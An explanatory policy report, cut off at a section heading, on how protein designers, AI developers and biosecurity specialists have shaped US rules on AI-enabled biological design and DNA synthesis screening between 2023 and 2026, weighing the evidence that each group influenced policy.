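# How protein designers and biological AI researchers influence AI biosecurity policy

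## Who are the researchers, what do they want to influence, and how can influence be recognised?

Protein design means computing the sequence of a protein that should fold into a chosen shape or perform a chosen function. Scientists now do most of it with AI, and they have built related models that work on DNA. These tools speed up the search for medicines and industrial enzymes, but they also worry officials because they could in principle help someone make a dangerous toxin or pathogen. Since 2023 the US government has written, revoked and rewritten rules meant to reduce that danger. Three groups have tried to shape the rules: academics who design proteins, companies that build AI, and specialists in biosecurity, who work to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents.

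### Protein design and biological AI models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things build nearly all their proteins from the same twenty kinds. The order of the amino acids, or sequence, largely determines how the chain folds, and the fold largely determines what the protein does, such as digesting starch, carrying oxygen or sticking to a virus. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, and RoseTTAFold, from an academic group, predict the fold from the sequence. Protein designers start instead with a shape, or a target that the protein should bind to. A model such as RFdiffusion proposes a structure, and other software then looks for a sequence likely to fold into it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the developers of AlphaFold and of Rosetta, an older family of protein modelling software.

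A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, whereas a general-purpose language model learns from all kinds of text. Policy writers often call the models that help with design "biological design tools". Some cost little enough for a university laboratory to build. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that training RoseTTAFold, which took eight graphics processors four weeks, would have cost about $10,000 at the time. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, reportedly cost $63 million.

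The two kinds of model have since become harder to tell apart. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that a general-purpose OpenAI model could carry out protein design workflows and reproduce published biological AI tools (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). OpenAI also sells a life sciences model directly to the designers' field (*OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, from the news site The Decoder).

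A protein design from any model is a computer file until somebody makes the protein. This usually means translating the design into a DNA sequence, ordering that DNA from a supplier and putting it into cells. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the order and the customer before shipping the DNA. Most of the policies below concern this screening.

The biosecurity questions are whether design tools could help a malicious person make something more harmful than nature provides, and whether they weaken screening. Suppliers look for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but a design tool can produce sequences that resemble nothing on record. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has warned that current screening tools could miss such designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity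 Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The main counterargument, also in the briefing, is that a design may not work, and nobody knows until someone has made and tested it.

*Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review from the University of Birmingham, reports that experts on weapons programmes, biotechnology, security and AI are widely split over how large the danger is, and that nobody had publicly tested the misuse potential of biological design tools directly. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the subject. With few measurements to go on, officials have to rely on the judgement of people who understand the tools, and those people have interests of their own.

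### Three groups and what each has at stake

Academic designers are researchers at universities and institutes, mainly protein designers, who build or use biological AI models. Moulange and colleagues describe a field of academic and start-up laboratories scattered across many countries, short of money and security expertise. These laboratories customarily publish their code and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) so that others can check and reuse them. A requirement to test models before release, or to limit who may download them, would burden such a laboratory more than it would OpenAI, and limiting downloads would also conflict with the field's custom of open publication. Some policy experts want government testing to cover these laboratories' models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington policy centre CSIS,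 recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

Designers also buy DNA, so screening rules affect them as customers. Many depend on federal grants, which can carry penalties. But screening DNA orders also gives designers an argument for leaving the models unregulated, which may be part of why academic bodies have welcomed it. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), whose members come from universities, industry and government, strongly supported a screening policy in its comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which writes much US science and biosecurity policy. EBRC (2025) added that its products do not necessarily reflect the views of every member.

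The most prominent companies are the frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a model release, classed all three new models as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk, which calls for extra safeguards under the company's own rules. A binding rule on models could delay such a release or make it more expensive, whereas a rule on DNA suppliers costs an AI company almost nothing and reduces the harm that could follow if its safeguards failed. But in June 2026 Anthropic also proposed that governments make frontier developers, including itself, test their models for catastrophic risks and publish the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service.

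DNA suppliers that screen carefully bear a cost that careless competitors avoid, so they have a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone. Biosecurity advocates appeal to this interest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, argued in its *Public Comment Response to RFI* that US leadership on AI safety and screening abroad could secure a level playing field for American AI developers and DNA suppliers.

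Biosecurity specialists work mainly to prevent the release of dangerous biology, mostly at policy centres, non-governmental organisations and government offices. Many of them aim to bring about regulation, so a new rule counts as success and helps to justify their funding. They risk losing credibility if a rule they championed proves useless or hampers ordinary research. Both concerns appear in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that runs its own programme on DNA security. In it, Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026) set goals for 2030 that include both screening by more than 80% of suppliers and cheap, easy access to DNA for legitimate customers. They concede that technical change could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say that they would then give it lower priority.

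The groups overlap. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold and also sells general-purpose models. Alexanian co-wrote the 2023 paper on design tools, then spent several years building an open-source screening tool and advising on policy before she joined Sentinel Bio. It makes sense to group people by the job they held when they made a request, though a professor may also have a company.

### The US decisions at stake

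Seven federal decisions between 2023 and 2026 set the terms of the argument:

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, with provisions on biology and a reporting duty for large models.
- 29 April 2024: OSTP publishes the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening ("nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA).
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office.
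- 5 May 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which gives OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework.
- 23 July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, dated in a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). It includes a call for enforceable screening requirements at federally funded institutions, according to Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.
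- 20 July 2026: the government issues a policy that ends federal funding for the riskiest experiments on pathogens.
- 5 November 2026: the White House issues a national screening policy in place of the 2024 framework, 15 months after the deadline, as NTI's biosecurity staff point out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), came closest to regulating the models themselves. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about their training of very powerful models, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department was to decide which models this covered. Until it did, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand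 times lower, 10²³, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

That lower threshold would have covered few academic designers. Moulange and colleagues estimate that training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about 270 times below the threshold. (They call it a "parameter threshold", but the order counts operations.) The order also placed the reporting duty on companies, which leaves the position of university laboratories unclear. It defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and RoseTTAFold has 130 million. The order contains no explanation of how that definition fits with the biological threshold. In practice, the order would have affected a handful of unusually large biological models in 2023, most plausibly from well-funded companies or institutes.

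Section 4.4 addressed biological risks through other measures and gave outside experts several chances to contribute. The Department of Homeland Security had to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators in assessing how AI might help people develop biological and other weapons. Its report to the President was to include recommendations on overseeing the training, publication and use of risky models. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies study on AI and biosecurity, covering models trained on biological data. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework for synthesis screening.

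OSTP delivered the framework two days after the 180-day deadline. Suppliers did not have to follow it, but researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that did. The same condition covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

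To qualify, a supplier had to screen each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, for "sequences of concern", which contribute to disease or toxicity. It could choose its own screening software, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under revisions made in September 2024, which OSTP listed on the release page for its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), suppliers should assess every customer's identity and, if an order contained a sequence of concern, verify that the customer had a legitimate use for it. They could exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk. Suppliers attested to their own compliance in a signed statement, which they renewed every year. The revisions gave researchers until April 2025 to comply.

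By then the White House had rescinded Executive Order 14110, including its reporting threshold for biological models. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 orders and memoranda from the previous administration, on subjects from refugees to oil drilling. Anyone who had disliked the threshold got what they wanted, but nothing in the document suggests that an argument about biology played a part.

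The screening framework is not on the list. The Trump administration still treated it as active policy in May 2025, when the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed OSTP to revise or replace it. The order also increased the penalties for breaking the rules. A grant recipient in violation may lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation may count against the recipient's employer.

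The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) deals explicitly with design work. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means making a biological agent more harmful in defined ways. The ban applies to proposals that include plans to make such an agent from a computer design. It does not cover purely computational research, even if the research aims to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concern. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) rightly presented this as a decision to watch the technology and leave its funding in place.

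The November 2026 screening policy follows the same division. The Congressional Research Service reads its duties as falling on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Since January 2025, the federal government has regulated the making of dangerous biology and the purchase of DNA, but has largely left the building of biological models alone. This is close to what academic designers would choose, though it is harder to establish whether they brought it about.

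### Four grades of evidence for influence

People who write about lobbying often confuse asking for a policy with getting it, and getting it with causing it. Four terms distinguish these claims.

*Access* means that officials heard the group, whether through a meeting, an invitation to testify or a place on a committee. Access can amount to very little. For example, when OSTP released the 2024 framework, it opened an email address for feedback and warned that not every message would get a reply.

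*Uptake* means that something the group requested appears in a policy, but the group may have taken its wording from an earlier policy. When EBRC supported a "commonsense approach" to screening, it was quoting Executive Order 14292, which Trump had already signed. If the phrase appears in a later policy, that is poor evidence that the wording came from the researchers' letter.

*Attribution* means that someone names the group as a source of the policy. Its strength as evidence depends heavily on who that person is. Monrad and colleagues called the November 2026 policy a milestone for "our effort" and thanked champions inside and outside government, which shows that they wanted the policy and welcomed it. Credit from an official in print is better evidence of influence, although officials also like to cite eminent scientists to support decisions they have already made.

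*Difference made* means that the policy would have been different, later or absent without the group. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the group had stayed silent, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence, such as a draft that changed after a meeting, an official's account of changing her mind, or an unusual provision that only one group had proposed.

Uptake alone proves little about influence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of adopting a measure if a group requests it and a 75% chance if the group says nothing. Out of 100 such cases with a request, the government adopts the measure in 80, and it would have adopted it in 75 of them anyway, assuming the request never puts officials off. Only 5 of the 80 adoptions, about 6%, depended on the group. If the chances were instead 30% with the request and 5% without, the government would adopt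 the measure in 30 cases out of 100, and 25 of those 30 adoptions, about 83%, would depend on the group.

An observer can use the same invented figures to judge how strongly a single adoption suggests influence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that officials heeded the request or ignored it, and then sees the measure adopted. With the first pair of figures, her confidence that officials heeded it should rise only from 50% to 80/(80 + 75), or about 52%. With the second pair, it should rise to 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%.

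Real policies don't come with such percentages, but we can often tell which pair they resemble. Synthesis screening as a general idea looks much more like the first. Private firms took the first steps towards it after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, well before any federal requirement, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Biden and Trump both ordered it, though they agreed on little else in this area. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to national security concern in both parties, industry support for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents. By June 2026 the heads of the main AI companies, Nobel laureates, security experts and DNA manufacturers were all signing the same letter in its favour, which the Foundation for American Innovation,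 one of the organisers, published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). With so many influences behind the idea, removing any one of them would probably have changed little.

Influence is easier to recognise in details. Fewer people were calling for a particular number, such as 10²³ operations, or a particular exemption, such as the one for purely computational research, and either could easily have been different. If one group proposed such a detail first, in similar words, and officials then adopted it, the case resembles the second pair of figures. Neither document names anyone as the source of these two provisions, so the text alone does not place them even in the grade of attribution.

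Failure is also ambiguous evidence. In the second invented case, the request makes adoption six times as likely, but the measure still fails 70 times out of 100, so a group can have substantial influence without getting a policy adopted. Academic designers' influence is especially likely to go unrecorded, because much of what they want is for officials not to write a rule. If officials drop a clause, only an earlier draft or the memory of someone who was in the room can show that it existed.

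## What have meetings between protein designers and officials produced?

Officials often decide in conversation which rules to write and which not to, so meetings can influence policy in ways that its text doesn't show. One well-documented series began with a summit in Seattle in October 2023. It led to voluntary commitments in March 2024 and a workshop in Washington in January 2025.

### The Seattle summit

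The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington is one of the leading centres in the field, and its director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On 25 October 2023, a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit, the institute gathered academics from around the world in Seattle to discuss the responsible use of their tools. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* lists public and private funders, specialists in DNA screening and cybersecurity, and representatives of OSTP among the guests. Its *Responsible AI in Protein Science* adds ethicists and scientific publishers. Neither account names a sponsor or any individual from OSTP.

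Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the "explicit model" was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources). Asilomar appeals to scientists because they wrote the first rules there and the government largely built on them.

The Seattle meeting's immediate results were more modest. The institute promised to keep talking to the agencies responsible for AI safety and to join a wider effort to write voluntary guidelines. It also endorsed screening by DNA manufacturers and was discussing stronger security with the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group that develops and applies screening methods.

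Biden signed Executive Order 14110 five days later. The summit almost certainly came too late to have led to the order, though the institute's account moves straight from one to the other, which could suggest a link. The order gave tasks and deadlines to agencies across the government, and its drafters would have settled most of the text well before the summit. The summit could more plausibly have affected the screening framework that OSTP, which had sent representatives, spent the next six months writing, but the institute doesn't claim that it did. The meeting is good evidence that protein designers had access to officials, but little evidence that they influenced policy.

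### The 2024 commitments

A task force turned the discussion into a text over the winter. Haydon was a member, and so was Samuel Curtis, who worked on AI policy at a non-profit and had co-written the 2023 paper on governing design tools with Moulange and colleagues. The result appeared on 8 March 2024, at a protein design conference in Boston, as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). Its signatories make ten commitments, and five of them bear closely on policy:

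- They will buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate industry-standard screening. One suggested way to carry this out is to support policies that require screening.
- They will help to improve screening, for example by building AI tools that detect hazardous sequences.
- They will keep evaluating their design software and try to reduce any "meaningful" risks, which may mean limiting the release of some of it.
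- They will review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings, which may include regulators.
- They will communicate the benefits and risks of their research, including by answering regulators' requests.

The signatories treat DNA manufacture as the key checkpoint because a computed protein cannot hurt anyone "unless it is physically produced". On the day of the launch, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a supporter of the statement, called for governments to regulate protein synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself", and wrote that he had promoted the idea at the UK summit, according to DailyAI. His position went further than the statement, whose signatories accepted a duty to assess their software before sharing it widely but insisted that nobody should use safety as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science".

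Nobody enforces the commitments. Each signatory decides how to carry them out and, in practice, which risks count as meaningful. Haydon told GeekWire that implementation is "the next and most important step."

The list of names grew by roughly 60 in the first week after launch and by 32 in the next thirteen months. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) gave more than 90 names on launch day, and the university's own announcement, UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024), gave more than 100 from over 20 countries. A week later there were 154 from 28 countries, according to *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) by Rosetta Commons, a consortium of scientists who develop and use the Rosetta software. By 24 April 2025 there were 186.

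*Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* gives a larger figure, over 250. Cherian and Hebbeler wrote it on behalf of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Their figure includes supporters as well as signatories. Anyone may join the separate list of supporters, but the organisers invited only active developers of the technology to sign.

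Two of the signatories already served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, co-chaired it, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was a member. The supporters include Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's senior director for biodefence, and Gerald Parker, who has also held a senior biosecurity post there. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, though two had signed by April 2025. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is among the 186 signatories, who are mainly academics, along with a good number of people from biotechnology companies.

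Seven weeks after the launch, OSTP published its screening framework, which made something close to the designers' promise a condition of federal funding. But Biden had ordered the framework in October, before the designers had promised anything, so the government may well have influenced the designers, rather than the other way around. The pledge could still have reassured OSTP that leading customers would not fight the rule. That reassurance would have been useful because the framework placed its requirements on customers, but it would not show in the text.

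The July 2026 research policy exempts most purely computational work, which also fits the statement's premise. The designers had put the reasoning in writing more than two years earlier. But this is at most a case of uptake, because LeCun and others had made the same case independently and an official could have reached it alone.

### The Washington workshop

After the launch, Rosetta Commons appointed Curtis as its first biosecurity fellow. His duties included planned meetings between designers and biosecurity policy experts (Rosetta Commons, 2024). The funding came from the consortium's software licence fees and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and Open Philanthropy (Rosetta Commons, 2024).

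The fellowship led to a two-day event in Washington on 9 and 10 January 2025. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes the opening reception at the Rockefeller Foundation, where three researchers spoke to policy professionals about the history of their field, a free set of teaching materials, and the field's use in designing vaccines. The Responsible Biodesign Workshop followed the next day, with four sessions on the biosecurity landscape, pandemic preparedness, regulation at the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, and ways to carry out the 2024 commitments.

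CEPI says that it and its partners convened the event. Rosetta Commons lists three partners: CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Open Molecular Software Foundation, which was the fellowship's fiscal sponsor. Neither account shows who paid for what. Rosetta Commons reports that policymakers took part but names no serving official. The timing was poor because Trump took office ten days later, and any political appointees who attended were about to leave government.

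In June, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published recommended actions for scientists, policy practitioners and funders. The actions in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* have three aims:

- to make DNA screening "AI-resilient", or able to catch dangerous sequences designed with AI;
- to assess the benefits and risks of design tools;
- to build forums in which scientists and policy practitioners keep meeting.

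None of these aims is to restrict models. Cherian and Hebbeler's summary for CEPI begins with the need for deeper analysis of the technology's benefits. CEPI has a stake in those benefits because it invests in vaccine research that uses Rosetta software.

Trump had already ordered a new screening framework when the recommendations came out. The AI Action Plan backed screening a month after the recommendations, but so many others also backed it that the match is weak evidence of their influence. Even the phrase "AI-resilient" doesn't identify the recommendations as the source, because scientists who met to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary also used it, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

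When it advertised for Curtis's successor, Rosetta Commons (2025) credited the fellowship with the workshop and with "engagement with U.S. policy discussions on AI safety", which is a careful and fair claim of access.

### How a broker works

An organisation that brings scientists and officials together makes several choices that affect what the officials hear. The first is whom to invite. Conveners tend to invite people they know, and in this field that group is small. Sebastian Rivera, first author of the workshop's recommendations, also co-wrote *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera and Mackelprang, 2025) at EBRC, with support from the National Science Foundation. According to its acknowledgements, ten people shaped the report through interviews, including Curtis, the former OSTP official Stephanie Guerra, and Sarah Carter, a consultant who co-wrote NTI's main report on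 AI and biology.

Next, somebody has to decide what the meeting will discuss, usually by circulating a paper beforehand. In June 2024, NTI brought more than 25 experts to Cambridge, England, to work on a research agenda, and the discussion started from a paper NTI had shared with them. Participants can object to such a paper, but they still spend the day discussing its categories.

Many of these meetings follow some version of the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. This allows people to be candid. An official can admit that a policy is failing, and a company scientist can describe a weakness in a product. But readers cannot judge a claim by its source. At an NTI meeting in April 2024, one participant remarked that AI's benefits would take investment "but the risks will come for free". NTI quoted the remark in its news report, and a version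 of it appeared three months later in NTI's white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024). Nobody outside the meeting can tell whether it came from a government, a company or a campaigner.

The convener's staff then usually draft the report or help draft it. Twelve people wrote the workshop's recommendations. Two worked for CEPI, one worked for Sentinel Bio, and three others were designers who had signed the 2024 commitments. Joint authorship gives both the designers and the partners a say in the wording.

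NTI published its report on AI and the life sciences on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order, and held a lunch on Capitol Hill nine days later. According to NTI, Carter and her co-author, Jaime Yassif of NTI, divided the technology into language models, design tools and automated laboratories, then explained the risks and their recommendations. Congressional staff rarely read a long report in full, so those with only an hour to spare would have relied on this talk. No protein designer was on the panel, so Congress heard about design tools from biosecurity specialists. NTI held another briefing for congressional staff with an arms control group, and that panel included a White House biodefence official. Such events let the organiser reach Congress and the executive branch together.

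### Three other brokers

One recommendation at NTI's lunch was an international forum on AI and biology, which NTI then began to build. The AIxBio Global Forum first met online in April 2024, with more than 25 participants, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, it has a standing membership and two technical working groups, one on biological design tools, which draft material for the full Forum to discuss. In the 2024 white paper, NTI planned for the Forum to become independent, with its own staff, within two to three years. NTI expected philanthropies or governments to fund the Forum and wanted to protect it from "undue influence" by any one funder. NTI was still publishing the Forum's work in 2026.

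NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* recommends, among other measures, a written framework for managed access, in which a developer gives different users different levels of access to a tool. NTI has also asked governments to promote safeguards through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives, and research funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants (NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*). Both requests would affect academic designers far more than any of the Washington workshop's headline aims.

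On 12 June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, hosted a single roundtable in Washington for more than 50 experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for it. The officials present included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, according to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Schumer and Houlahan are Democrats, and Republicans then controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress.

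FAS published five policy options:

- a government programme to measure quickly how much AI helps people with biological tasks;
- sustained research funding on the same question;
- stronger DNA screening;
- managed access to AI models with biological abilities;
- better coordination between federal agencies.

FAS drew up the options itself and said that participants did not necessarily endorse them. The options appeared in January 2026, seven months after the roundtable and nearly six months after the AI Action Plan. One participant had complained that the research guiding policy in 2025 rested on AI models from 2022, and the report's seven-month delay is a smaller lag of the same kind.

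The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has worked in Congress since 2020 through a steering committee that it sponsors and manages. Senators and representatives from both parties serve as the committee's honorary co-chairs. According to the center's *The Capitol Hill Steering Committee on Health Security*, the committee holds quarterly public events and private roundtables for congressional staff. In October 2025 it also met with more than a dozen congressional offices in one day. These meetings have mainly produced contact with lawmakers and their staff, with no joint report or list of demands. The committee is therefore probably the best of the three at reaching people who write laws, but its influence is probably the hardest to trace.

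Its February 2024 session on AI and biotechnology had speakers from the biotechnology commission, the National Security Council, the Energy Department and OpenAI, and the center's director moderated. They discussed the biology provisions of Biden's order, including their implementation, and Congress's role. Nobody on the panel represented an academic design laboratory. The designers published their commitments a month later.

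### Do conveners filter what officials hear?

Critics can object that the people who convene and fund a meeting decide which scientists an official meets and which of their opinions the summary includes. Two documents support this objection. In the 2024 commitments, designers wrote that the benefits of current tools "far outweigh the potential for harm". The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (July 2025) warned that, without enough guardrails, within a few years someone might be able to design a pathogen worse than any in nature. The two claims are compatible, since the first concerns current tools and the second future ones, but an official who read only the first document would get a very different sense of urgency from one who read only the second.

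Both the emphasis and the signatories differ. Of the 40 people listed under the Forum's statement, only the Harvard geneticist George Church is also among the designers' 186 signatories. Several other specialists on the Forum's list, such as Hebbeler and James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, had joined the designers' list of supporters.

The funders overlap too. Sentinel Bio helped pay for Curtis's fellowship and was a partner in the Washington event. Its employee Claire Qureshi co-wrote the event's recommendations, belongs to NTI's Forum and signed the Forum's statement. Sentinel Bio also works with CEPI on biosecurity for CEPI's own AI systems, and a Sentinel Bio co-founder, Joshua Monrad, advises the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Institute for Progress. Open Philanthropy, the fellowship's other outside funder, gave the Johns Hopkins center $86,981 for a scholars' programme,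 according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. That grant was small and was not for the steering committee, but a few funders with similar concerns support many of the places where designers and officials meet.

Overlap gives funders an opportunity to filter, but it does not prove that they do. One test is whether the designers' position changed once the money arrived. Sentinel Bio cares a great deal about DNA security, and screening comes first among the workshop's aims. But the Institute for Protein Design had backed screening in October 2023, and designers had promised to use screened suppliers in March 2024, before Curtis's fellowship began. Sentinel Bio seems to have amplified an opinion that the designers already held. (This would be less reassuring if the same funders had also paid for Seattle.)

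The FAS roundtable's conclusions can also be compared with the papers that participants received beforehand, which FAS published. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the roundtable, wrote one of the papers. He concluded that the United States must work towards "a regime of oversight and regulation over high-risk AI systems". The sponsor therefore helped to frame the discussion, but its largest request is missing from the conclusions, as none of the five options is a binding rule on models. FAS suggested that developers "could adopt" managed access, and it noted that many of the gravest risks remain speculative.

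Filtering by omission is harder to rule out, because the published accounts of the Seattle and Washington meetings record no disagreement, and it is hard to believe that the scientists there all agreed. Some designers presumably find screening a nuisance, and others might welcome limits on the most capable models, but an official who relied on those accounts would not learn of either view.

The conveners reply that without them most laboratories would not be heard. NTI made a version of this argument when it proposed the Forum, saying that work on safeguards was fragmented, was confined to a few mostly Western companies and organisations, and had no international meeting place. Curtis (2025), in *Reflections on Rosetta Commons' Inaugural Biosecurity Fellowship*, wrote that his year had convinced him of the need for "sustained dialogue between scientists and policy practitioners". A laboratory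 with a dozen students has no government affairs office, and an official cannot consult all 186 signatories in some 30 countries. Somebody has to choose a few of them, and a convener who knows the field will probably choose better than a busy official.

This argument is persuasive for small laboratories but less so for large ones. The Institute for Protein Design, which won a five-year grant of $45 million in 2019, got OSTP to attend its own summit. People associated with Rosetta Commons also wrote to the government directly in December 2024 (Rosetta Commons' *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2024)).

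Public money can also fund these meetings. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation sponsored a two-day workshop on publishing computational research about biological agents. The National Academies hosted it for 250 participants from government, industry and academia. Hosts of publicly funded meetings also choose the speakers, but they don't depend on a funder with its own campaign. Private conveners could answer much of the objection by publishing their guest lists, sponsors and advance papers. FAS disclosed its sponsor and papers, but not its full guest list.

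## Do articles in scientific journals become policy proposals?

Scientists can also put a proposal to officials by publishing it, without waiting for an invitation. A group that sends a comment letter to an agency usually answers the agency's questions by the agency's deadline, and its letter may be one of thousands. Scientists who write a policy article choose their own question. If a journal such as *Science* accepts the article, they also gain an editor's endorsement, a good chance of press coverage, and a permanent text that congressional staff can cite in a memo.

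Acceptance by a journal shows that an editor found an argument interesting, not that the measure would work. Articles are also too short to settle who would run a scheme or pay for it. David Baker's January 2024 proposal filled one page of *Science*, and a 2026 proposal on biological data filled four. Officials don't have to reply to an article, and it usually reaches policy only if someone brings it into the process, such as a witness who cites it before Congress or an official who helped write it. The best evidence of an article's influence is therefore a citation or an unusual phrase repeated from it.

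### A log of all synthetic DNA

Three months after the Seattle summit, Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, proposed that manufacturers screen and log every DNA sequence they make. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, helped develop modern DNA sequencing and synthesis and sits on the advisory board of Baker's institute. Conversations at the summit inspired the editorial, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024).

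Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already voluntarily screened orders against an agreed list of pathogen components. Baker and Church proposed requiring each synthesis machine to run a cryptographic search for short, exact matches before it made a new sequence. The same practices would extend to benchtop machines, whose owners can make sequences without ordering them from anyone.

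Baker and Church's more unusual idea was to keep a record of everything that anyone synthesises, because screening can miss proteins designed from scratch. The record would be encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Under a policy of "selective revelation", investigators could query it only in exceptional circumstances and by criteria fixed in advance. If a new biological threat appeared, they could trace its DNA to its origin. Baker and Church thought this would work because biology is so complex that nobody is likely to make a dangerous agent at the first attempt. They also hoped that the record would deter people from trying.

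They were less supportive of rules on software. They warned that overly restrictive AI regulation could hold back protein design, and they urged funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. They wanted an international group such as the industry consortium to take the lead, working with governments.

Biosecurity specialists broadly welcomed the proposal but doubted its reach. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter 2024), Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham pointed out that a state could avoid screening by making its own DNA, and she thought controls on the design tools would deter states better. Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech expected officials to attach any rule to federal research grants. Such a rule would fall mainly on universities, which she thought were probably not the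 main source of risk. But she also said the authors' prestige made their call more likely to be heard.

The screening half of the proposal is weak evidence that the designers influenced policy, because Biden's order came first and they seem to have borrowed from it. They hoped that protein design would proceed in a "safe, secure, and trustworthy manner", which echoes the order's title.

The log is a better test because few others were asking for it. The phrase "selective revelation" reappeared in a 2025 statement on AI that scientists wrote after a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. They suggested using such protocols to log synthesis orders confidentially, Rice University reported. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, an article from April 2026, also lists encrypted logging as a possible safeguard. So the idea spread among scientists, but nothing in the Congressional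 Research Service's account of the November 2026 screening policy resembles a shared, encrypted archive. Supporters of mandatory screening asked Congress for recordkeeping in 2026, but a supplier can keep its own order records without contributing to a shared archive.

The National Academies' 2025 report on AI in the life sciences cited Baker and Church's editorial for its warning that someone could redesign a known toxin to get past screening, not for its proposed remedy. The evidence for the log therefore shows only access, meaning that people who advise the government read the editorial. There is evidence of uptake for screening, but of the weakest kind, because the policy was already being developed.

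### Safeguards inside the design tools

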